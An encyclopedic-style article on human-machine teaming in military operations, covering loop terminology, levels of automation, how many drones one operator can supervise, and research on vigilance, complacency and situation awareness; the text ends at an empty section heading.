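# Human-machine teaming and psychological dependence on autonomous systems in military operations

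## Autonomous weapons, decision aids and the words for relying on them

In human-machine teaming, people and machines with some autonomy share a task and adjust to each other. In military use, the machine typically searches, tracks, sorts or steers, while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. After working this way for a long time, a person or unit may develop psychological dependence, becoming unable or unwilling to do the task without the system. The term describes a relationship with equipment and is not a clinical diagnosis.

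Armed forces are acquiring such machines quickly. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports the announcement alongside an estimate that drones of all kinds account for 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine. The command is still a plan, and the deadline for working out how to set it up is October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon already has more than 300 AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of them, including some that identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone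 would keep monitoring it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The kinds of system

Air-defence systems are the oldest case. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles at short range. The politics researcher Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that it can reportedly track six targets at once. Once its crew switches it to automatic, it can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision. Eighteen countries operate Patriot, a larger, land-based system. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles, and newer variants can engage aircraft, cruise and ballistic missiles, and loitering munitions. The crew can choose between automatic and semi-automatic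 engagement and, separately, between automatic and manual identification of what the radar detects.

Drones with onboard guidance are much more varied. A loitering munition flies over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) documents 24 models, and *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (SIPRI, 2017) separates those that can engage on their own from those that cannot. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) treats them as the latest step in a long development. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb. In Vietnam, operators marked the target with a laser and the bomb steered to it, and by the late 1990s they only had to enter coordinates. With the target-recognition software now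 in development, the operator defines a set of permissible targets and an area, and the weapon looks for a match. One reason for moving the search on board is that a drone that depends on a radio link is of little use once the enemy jams the signal.

Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones are called "loyal wingmen". A pilot assigns tasks to a handful of relatively cheap aircraft, which fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) lists seven countries with at least one active programme, including the United States, China, Russia and Turkey. In October 2023 one such aircraft, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, made its first flight alongside crewed aircraft with an onboard AI system controlling it (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, *What, Why and When?*, 2024).

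Decision-support systems recommend, rank or label, but they have no weapon attached and leave the formal decision to a person. Project Maven, the best-known American example, detects and tags objects or people of interest in surveillance material so that analysts know where to look first. In 2021 the US Air Force secretary said the service had put automated target recognition into a live "kill chain", the military term for the sequence from spotting a target to striking it. Anthropic says that national security agencies also use its Claude large language models for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

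### One engagement, from finding to assessing

Before an army strikes a missile launcher at the edge of a wood, someone has to find it, for instance with a drone's camera, and identify it as a launcher and not a timber lorry. Someone then has to decide whether to attack, with what, and at what risk to people nearby. After the strike, someone has to assess whether the launcher is out of action and what else the explosion hit. In the now familiar division of labour that Rickli and colleagues describe, a person flies the drone, image-recognition software picks out the target, and the operator either passes the location to an artillery unit or drops a payload from the drone. People still do nearly everything except identify the target.

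Other systems take over longer stretches. The entries below are typical cases, and individual models differ.

| System | Find | Identify | Decide | Strike | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support software | Software scans the data | Software proposes, a person confirms | A person, sometimes with a recommended weapon | A separate weapon and its crew | Analysts, from new imagery |
| Loyal wingman | Aircraft, on the pilot's tasking | Aircraft and pilot | Pilot | Aircraft | Aircraft and pilot |
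| Loitering munition with target recognition | Munition, within a set area | Munition | People set target type and area; the munition picks the individual target | Munition | People, by other means, since the munition is gone |
| Air defence in automatic mode | Radar | Software | People choose the mode; software picks the individual target | Gun or missile | Radar and crew |

In the "decide" column, saying that a human made the decision can mean that a person approved a particular target, or that a person approved a category of targets nobody had yet seen. When a crew switches a Phalanx to automatic, no person chooses the individual missile at the moment of firing, but people have chosen the mode and the place, and accepted in advance that the gun will fire at whatever meets its criteria. US policy treats this as enough in principle. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over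 the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

The word "decide" still formally applies to the person using decision-support software, but the software determines which objects that person sees and how they are described. An analyst who reviews only flagged objects cannot notice the ones the software passed over.

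### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort these arrangements by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a person in the loop, the machine needs that person's approval to use force. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to a target that a human has picked. With a person on the loop, the machine acts unless someone stops it, as when a Patriot crew watches the system engage in automatic mode and can call off a shot. Militaries accept this arrangement for its speed. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons allowed supervised systems to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers, as long as the systems did not select humans as targets. With a person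 out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can step in, as when a loitering munition searches for targets by itself after losing its radio link.

Which of these positions applies often depends on the mode a machine is in. A Patriot battery's crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Official definitions can also span more than one position. The US definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes systems that an operator can override, so it covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" weapons.

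The labels also do not describe how carefully a person considers each decision. An officer is in the loop whether they approve forty proposed targets in ten minutes or spend a day on one. Kahn argues for this reason that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, and that the larger risks lie in how people use these systems and over-rely on them. Testing this psychological claim requires more exact terms than the loop labels.

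### Trust, reliance and dependence at a radar console

An operator at an air-defence console may see a track labelled "hostile" on the screen. The track is the radar's running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading, and the software adds the label.

Trust is what the operator believes about the label. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines it as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to perform its tasks. Reliance is what the operator does with the label, such as firing because of it, checking it or ignoring it. What operators do can easily differ from what they believe. An operator who doubts the software but has ten seconds before impact may act on the label anyway, and one who trusts it may still check because the drill requires it. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. If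 the labels are right 98 times in 100 over open sea and 80 times in 100 near a civilian air route, an operator who feels equally sure in both places has misjudged their reliability in at least one.

Complacency means monitoring an aid less often than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. After months of correct labels, for example, an operator may too rarely compare them with the track's speed, height and transponder signal. The operator is complacent even if the labels happen to be right and a whole tour passes without a mistake.

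Automation bias means using the label in place of one's own check. An operator who fires on a track labelled "hostile" without looking at its steady climb along an airliner's route makes an error of commission. An operator who misses an incoming missile while waiting for the software to flag it makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, as when an operator overrules a correct "friendly" label on a hunch. These terms depend on what the operator did as well as on the outcome. An operator who checks a wrong label against all the available evidence, finds nothing amiss and fires has made a terrible mistake but has not shown automation bias.

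Dependence shows when the software that labels tracks fails and the crew can no longer sort them by hand, or will not try. This differs from the out-of-the-loop problem, where an operator may still have the skill but has lost awareness of the current situation and takes over slowly or wrongly.

Military research has no established measure of psychological dependence. Most studies show a participant a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, and record whether the participant follows it, which measures reliance in a single session. To demonstrate dependence, which involves change over months or years, a researcher would have to test people without the system both before and after they had grown used to it.

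Even trust is hard to measure. Konaev and colleagues list brain recordings, analysis of facial expressions, questionnaires and observed behaviour among the methods in use. One common behavioural measure is whether people take the machine's advice. This is reliance as defined above, so a study that reports on "trust" may not have measured anyone's beliefs. Questionnaire results can also seem to conflict. In one survey of 18,000 adults, 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States, yet in an earlier study of attitudes to robots the American participants were the most positive. Neither result helps much in predicting how a sergeant will respond to a label.

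### What "teaming" adds to tool use

A gun crew also depends on its gun, but few people would call the gun a teammate. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) distinguish teaming by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both human and machine. They contrast this with artillery, where the crew can predict what the gun will do and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that the crew must take into account. A drone that classifies targets by itself produces information on which the operator's next order depends.

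Rickli and colleagues define teaming much more strictly. They require two-way communication, tasks that pass back and forth as the situation changes, a shared awareness of that situation, real autonomy, and shared mental models, meaning compatible working pictures of the job and of each other. By this standard, Project Maven falls between a tool and a collaborator, and the loyal wingman is closer to a team but still not one. The drone operator with image-recognition software does not qualify either, although that arrangement fits the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 description of teaming as "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics. The Atlantic Council, by contrast, wants the Pentagon to widen its definition to include decision-support software, so that planners do not overlook uses that involve no robot. Rickli and colleagues counter that a term covering every use of a machine has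 no analytical value.

Academic research has the same problem. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads, how members communicate and how much they depend on each other's work. They found five distinct types of team, all called human-AI teams. In one of the papers they discuss, a person and a face-recognition system decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission to take photographs. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one type apply to another, which is a reason for caution when someone cites "research on human-AI teams" in support of a weapon.

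The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has pleaded for designers to drop the image of "intelligent autonomous teammates" and speak of powerful tools, as *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes him as saying that the metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities when they could exploit what computers do differently. His other objection concerns responsibility. A human colleague who calls a track hostile can explain why and answer for the call afterwards, whereas software cannot be held responsible. An operator who thinks of the software as a colleague may therefore trust it more than it deserves.

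Shneiderman's critics say that his examples are too simple to represent the complex, parallel tasks for which people want machine teammates, and *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* describes the tool view as a minority position. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) replies that teaming never implied equal authority or responsibility, since human teams have leaders too, and that the human should stay in charge. This concedes a good deal, because a machine with no authority or responsibility is a teammate only in the sense that it coordinates with people, which one can describe without the word. Whether the word does harm is a separate, empirical question that depends on whether operators check software's output less when they hear it called a teammate.

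Official documents already use the term, though the question remains open. US Army guidance of October 2026 lists "manned-unmanned teaming" alongside breaching systems and watercraft resupply among the things to field faster by fiscal year 2028, The National Law Review reports. In that list, the phrase simply refers to a category of equipment.

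## How the operator becomes a supervisor

A soldier who flies a small attack drone by hand is busy from launch to impact, watching the camera picture, correcting for wind, searching for a target and steering the drone into it. Automation takes over these tasks one by one. An autopilot that holds height and heading frees the soldier's hands. With navigation software, the soldier picks points on a map instead of moving a stick. Tracking software can fly the last stretch once the soldier has marked a vehicle on the screen. With target-recognition software, the soldier describes a type of target and an area, launches the drone and waits, so an army has little reason to give the soldier only one drone.

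Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review with authors from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, note that automation rarely removes the need for a human but tends to turn the human into a supervisor, and that monitoring the machine often adds complexity. A text from HFES, the professional society for human-factors researchers, divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A soldier operating a drone plans and programs before launch by choosing the area, the type of target and the conditions for breaking off, then monitors the drone throughout the flight. Diagnosing and intervening may take a few seconds or never happen, and the soldier learns from the recordings afterwards. The soldier's main influence over what the drone hits therefore comes before take-off, when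 they know least about what it will encounter.

The pattern is much older than military drones. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of automated workplaces whose operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People tend to lose vigilance in such jobs, but the machine's design also matters because it determines what the supervisor can still decide.

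### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. An operator at the surface could not comfortably steer every movement through a slow and noisy link, so the question was how much to hand to a computer. Their answer was a scale of ten levels, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

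1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
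9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether it informs the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The boundary between "in the loop" and "on the loop" lies between levels 5 and 6. The screen may look almost the same at both, with a proposed target and a button. But if the operator is distracted or has fainted, the weapon does not fire at level 5 and does fire at level 6. From level 7 upward, the operator cannot stop an action under way. The crew of a level 7 gun firing at a stream of missiles can still stop the next shot, so they are out of the loop for each single shot but on the loop for the whole engagement.

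A single level of automation, even an average, poorly describes a machine that performs several tasks. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself without human input (level 10), but a person may have found and chosen its target without a computer's help (level 1).

### Rating each stage separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They rated the level of automation at each stage separately, from low to high. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave another to a person, so two systems with the same degree of human approval can be very different.

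An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes three Ukrainian systems that make good examples: armed ground robots that held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 under remote control; Avengers, a platform that analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week; and Octopus, an interceptor designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The ratings below are approximate and based on these public descriptions.

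| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ground robot | Low: a person looks through its cameras | Low: the person interprets the picture | Low: the person decides | Medium: the robot carries out remote commands |
| Avengers | High: feeds flow in from many drones and cameras | High: software finds and identifies objects | Low: people validate targets and allocate munitions | None: separate weapons and crews |
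| Octopus | High | High | High: software selects within rules that people set beforehand | High |

On the ten-level scale, Avengers would score perhaps 3 or 4, nearer to the ground robot than to Octopus. On the four ratings, however, Avengers is much more like Octopus in the first two stages, which produce nearly everything the person knows when choosing.

This can settle the choice in advance. Suppose an officer has orders to strike any enemy missile launcher with no civilians within 200 metres. The software reports a launcher, marks it as enemy and shows no civilians nearby. The officer still gives the order to strike, but has little left to decide after accepting those three facts. To reach a different answer, the officer would have to doubt one of them and redo the analysis from the footage in whatever time remains. An officer who cannot do that is choosing only formally, although the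 "choosing" stage is still rated low.

Some decisions remain with people. Ukrainian officials stress that Avengers is a filter and does not replace human judgment, and The Cipher Brief lists allocating scarce munitions and managing escalation among the things people still do. An officer can accept the software's identification of an object as a launcher and still decide that it is not worth one of the last six missiles.

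The same problem can arise where the software offers several options. *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, a page of research questions and related papers from the US Air Force's Air University, summarises a 2025 position paper by Captain Hudson Pearce on defence against small drones. Pearce proposes that software combine the sensor data and present the operator with clear options such as jamming, misdirection or physical destruction. That is level 3, and according to the summary it preserves human accountability. But every option in the example treats the object as hostile, so the operator may choose a method without ever considering whether the object is an attacker.

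The Cipher Brief suggests that at 12,000 identifications a week, human validation may become a fiction, with exhausted analysts "rubber-stamping" what the software proposes. Spending five minutes on each identification would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each, which is a manageable staff for an army at war. Three analysts working the same hours would have about 36 seconds for each identification. Judging whether validation is real therefore requires knowing not just the volume, but also how many people do the checking and how many of the 12,000 objects anyone proposes to attack.

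### How many machines one person can supervise

The standard estimate starts from two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Each machine therefore goes through a cycle of NT + IT and occupies the operator for only IT of it. The operator can spend the rest of the cycle on other machines, so the number they can handle is the length of the cycle divided by the time each machine takes:

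(NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits fan-out, a measure of how many robots one person can run, to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. If a drone can fly unattended for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the cycle lasts 5 minutes and one person can run 4/1 + 1 = 5 drones.

This works only if each drone needs help at the exact moment the operator finishes with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, WT. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell treat waiting as an addition to interaction time, which turns the formula into:

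NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 1 minute of waiting, the same operator can run 4/(1 + 1) + 1 = 3 drones.

The addition makes sense for unnoticed problems, because the operator does lose those minutes. But the formula counts time in a queue twice, because the operator is doing useful work on one drone while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a cautious upper limit, not as a forecast of how many vehicles a particular person could control.

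They tried it out on 12 people, nine of them active-duty officers or members of the reserve officer training corps. None had flown drones on real operations. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft sent to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. There were four versions of the supporting software, with three people assigned to each:

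- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a visual timeline
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the participant had 30 seconds to veto (level 6 on the older scale)

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the participant had not realised that they needed help. Participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. Even the smallest drop, 36%, came with the automatic-firing version, which should have left people the most time to look around.

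Participants who received recommendations had particular trouble. They became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods that the software predicted for later, and overlooked drones that needed attention immediately. With three people per version, this result is only suggestive, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The lower limits are predictions, because every participant had four drones and nobody measured the number at which supervision broke down.

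### What the formula leaves out

An operator supervising the ideal number of machines never rests, but Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, 70% of a five-minute cycle is three and a half minutes, which is enough time to handle three drones, not counting any waiting.

The formula also uses averages, but drones in combat tend to need help at the same time. Five drones that each need a minute of help every five minutes may all need it together when they cross the same belt of air defences, and the last one will then wait four minutes. Waiting time also grows with the size of the fleet, so a figure measured with four drones may be far too low for eight.

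A further assumption is that the machines are identical and their tasks independent. A pilot directing loyal wingman drones may have one jam a radar so that another can strike, and neglecting the jammer puts both at risk. Switching between drones also takes time, because the pilot has to recall what each was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure this time but could not, because mouse clicks show when an operator turns to a drone but not when the operator has understood its situation.

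For weapons, the formula's most serious omission is the quality of the operator's decisions. Interaction time ends when the machine is performing acceptably again, even if the operator judged badly. If the operator in the example cuts each interaction from 60 seconds to 30, the formula gives 4/0.5 + 1 = 9 drones. That gain could come from a better display or from a less careful look at each target, and a maker's advertised figure of nine drones per operator doesn't show which.

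The number of machines one person can control varies widely across experiments. Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports earlier results of eight to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, but adds that some tasks have no such plateau. There is therefore probably no general human limit that planners could write into doctrine, and the number has to come from tests of the particular task.

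### One command for a hundred machines

Swarms get around the limit by letting the operator command groups instead of individual robots. When each robot needs its own commands, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. A command to a whole group spreads the interaction time across its members. In the worked example, an operator who needs one minute per group can run five groups, or 100 drones if each group has 20.

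DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested something close to this with real machines in its OFFSET programme. The field exercises took place in mock towns at military training sites, and the last one involved more than 100 ground and air vehicles of different types. According to Oregon State University, the commander selected a "play" and made minor adjustments to it, much like a quarterback in American football, instead of driving the vehicles. The commander reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

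*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can. The commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions, but an algorithm that estimates overall workload from five components frequently placed the commander above the overload threshold. Both findings were measured in the field, so they are better evidence of feasibility than marketing claims or simulations with students. But completing a mission is a much easier standard than judging every object that 100 machines encounter. A commander who picks a play for 20 vehicles approves a pattern of behaviour, and the vehicles work out the individual movements.

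### Why armed forces want more machines per person

In Ukraine, the pressure comes partly from casualties. The Cipher Brief reports that Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and that one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours. Replacements are scarce. When he took office, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. Frontline units operate at 50 to 60% of authorised strength, and some at 30%.

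Machines, by contrast, are plentiful. An attack drone can cost as little as $400, and Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy them, enough for seven million at that price. Each drone flies only once, so a pilot can use many, but only one at a time when flying by hand.

Only some of these pressures lead to supervision. Protecting operators requires distance, but a person can still steer a drone from another city. The armed ground robots worked this way, with operators in safe locations and a reload every 48 hours. Using fewer people requires each person to run more machines, which leads to supervisory control. Jamming requires the drone to operate on its own at least while the link is down. The remedies also interact, because an operator who moves further back depends more on a link that the enemy can attack.

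Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". In the near term, he wants them to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal is full autonomy. According to The Cipher Brief, full autonomy remains rare, and most systems use automation to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the drone in the last moments before impact.

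Nearly all these figures come from people with a stake in them. A brigade that has lost its operators wants more of them, and a new minister may want to show how bad things were when he arrived. The losses and shortages credibly explain why Ukraine is automating, but they are not evidence that one supervisor can do the work of several pilots.

The best-known claim of that kind concerns the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports, based on a 2024 report by Probasco, that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system with 20 people and matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which needed more than 2,000. The paper also mentions a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the staffing ratio is also about 100 to 1, so these may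 not be two separate achievements.

A saving on this scale is plausible for some of the work, because software can search imagery, merge reports and pass coordinates along in seconds, tasks that much of a large headquarters used to do by hand. But the comparison is weak as a measurement because nobody ran the two cells side by side. A fair test would give them the same number of targets against the same enemy, count wrong identifications as well as correct ones, and include the engineers and data staff who keep the software running. Until someone does that, the figure of 20 people is best read as a claim about how fast a small staff can process targets, not how well it can check them.

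Plans for uncrewed forces rest on similar expectations. Lyons and colleagues give the usual argument that autonomous systems multiply a force because fewer soldiers can carry out the same mission, and they add that this holds "in theory". Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's ambassador in London, predicts large AI-powered swarms across all domains in the near future. The US Army's personnel staff and the university that trains special operations forces are still asking researchers how to increase the "span of control a person has over the technology they use". The Air University page that lists this question also lists one about when soldiers should and should not trust AI.

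## Why people monitor reliable machines badly

A soldier supervising several drones spends much of the time waiting for one of them to have a problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the worst delays occurred when participants did not notice a problem, which left a drone waiting more than four minutes on average. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1940s, first in people watching for rare signals and later in people supervising machines that had taken over that task.

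### Vigilance over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could search a screen before starting to miss contacts. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of the job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened only 12 times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 jumps.

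Air force cadets missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and 28% in the last. Researchers call this drop in detection the vigilance decrement, and most of it came early. The drop was fairly small, about one extra miss among the 12 signals in each half-hour, but on an anti-submarine patrol that miss could be the submarine the crew was sent to find.

The rarity of the signal matters as well as the length of the watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had people look for tools in cluttered artificial images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A supervisor of good software is also looking for something rare, because better software makes fewer errors.

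Neither experiment gave people a machine to supervise. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues came closer by having 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours with little to do. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. The best performer concentrated more than most, but some of the next best were distracted for about a third of the session, so distraction did not always prevent good performance.

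### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Vigilance research explains why people miss things when they have only one dull task. Operators usually have several tasks, and they hand one to a machine to free themselves for the rest. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes an experiment based on this situation.

The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, did three jobs at once on a computer screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. Software handled most of the third job. A pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge sixteen times every ten minutes. Normally a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, the green "OK" light stayed on,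 and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The fault disappeared after ten seconds whether or not the participant had seen it.

For some participants, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For others, it caught 9 of 16 in every block. For a third group, it alternated between the two rates. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

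People using software whose reliability alternated soon caught more than 80% of its failures. Those using software with constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap grew over two hours. In the journal version of this research, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that the gap appeared at about 20 minutes. Later writers usually quote that paper's detection rates as roughly 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability.

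For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software's fault detection off completely. The group whose software had constant reliability improved but still did worse than the other group, although both had done equally well by hand at the start. Total failure is the most important case for a weapon crew because that is when the crew's attention is needed most.

Surprisingly, when the software's reliability was constant, it made no significant difference to people's monitoring whether it caught 14 faults in 16 or only 9. People who faced seven failures every ten minutes had plenty of reminders that the software was poor, yet they apparently monitored it no better than people who faced two. The researchers explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature commitment, in which a person forms a view of a device early and stops revising it if the device keeps behaving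 the same way. However, about six people worked with each constant rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The other surprise is that the people who monitored the gauges poorly did no better with the joystick or the fuel, even if they had more attention left for those tasks.

The effect seems to require competing work. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. This seems inconsistent with Mackworth's result, since his signals came about twice as often as the better software's failures. One likely reason for the difference is that a double jump was over in a moment, while a gauge fault could stay visible for ten seconds. An armed force might avoid the problem by giving each person one screen and no other task, for short periods, but armed forces want each person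 to run more machines.

### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor who notices the failure still has to take over. Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, studied this step using the concept of situation awareness, which she defines as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Someone can perceive a situation without understanding it. For example, a drone operator may see that a vehicle has stopped at a bridge but not know that it has been following an ambulance for ten minutes.

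Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Their share of the work ranged from making every decision alone to watching the program make them. Then the program failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

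People who had been watching a program choose took longer to decide, and slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Those under full automation could still report the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route learns how the roads connect by comparing the alternatives, a step that someone watching a program choose can skip.

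This differs from complacency because it can affect someone who watches the screen conscientiously the whole time. So ordering operators to pay closer attention may not help much, because they need to do some of the thinking themselves.

Which part of a task people keep affects how well they recover when the automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber gave 30 people a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and machine, and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, it helped people most when it carried out the actions, but people who had been removed from carrying out actions recovered worse when it failed.

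People can sometimes return to manual control without difficulty. In a separate experiment in the 1992 Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three cockpit jobs for ten minutes, handed it back for ten, and repeated the cycle four times. People did better at the other jobs during the automated periods, although the benefit shrank with practice. They did no worse at the automated job once they got it back. But while it was automated, they noticed only 50% of the small deviations the researchers had planted in tracking, 40% of those in gauge monitoring and 25% of those in fuel management.

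The return was probably easy because the handover came on schedule. The participants did not have to discover that something had failed or work out what the machine had been doing. The same is true of a crew member who hands over to software for a ten-minute meal break. An operator with 30 seconds to veto an automatic shot has a much harder task, because if it takes 20 seconds to understand the scene, only ten are left for the decision.

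### Bainbridge and the cases that remain

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they regard people as slow and unreliable, yet they leave people to do the tasks they could not work out how to program, monitor the machine, and intervene when it fails.

Suppose air-defence software correctly sorts 95 tracks in 100 and marks the other five as uncertain. The operator used to judge all 100, most of which were easy to identify, such as airliners and obvious missiles. Now the operator judges only the five uncertain ones, which might include an aircraft with a broken transponder or a drone flying where friendly drones also fly. The operator's error rate will rise even if their ability has not changed, because the easy cases are no longer counted. A commander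 who compares error rates from before and after the software was introduced might wrongly conclude that the operators have become careless.

Their ability may also change over time, since they get less practice, but Bainbridge's point does not depend on this. She also noticed that when a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, or weigh it faster, the person cannot check that decision in real time by repeating it. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator supervising an interceptor that picks its own targets can see that it is flying towards the front and away from the town, but probably cannot redo its classification of a shape moving at 200 kilometres an hour.

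Bainbridge did not test her argument experimentally, and her examples came largely from industrial plants. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley restated part of the argument for modern systems and called it the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they have to. They are therefore less able to handle each failure, but a more reliable system also fails less often, so it does not necessarily cause more harm overall.

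### What attention explains

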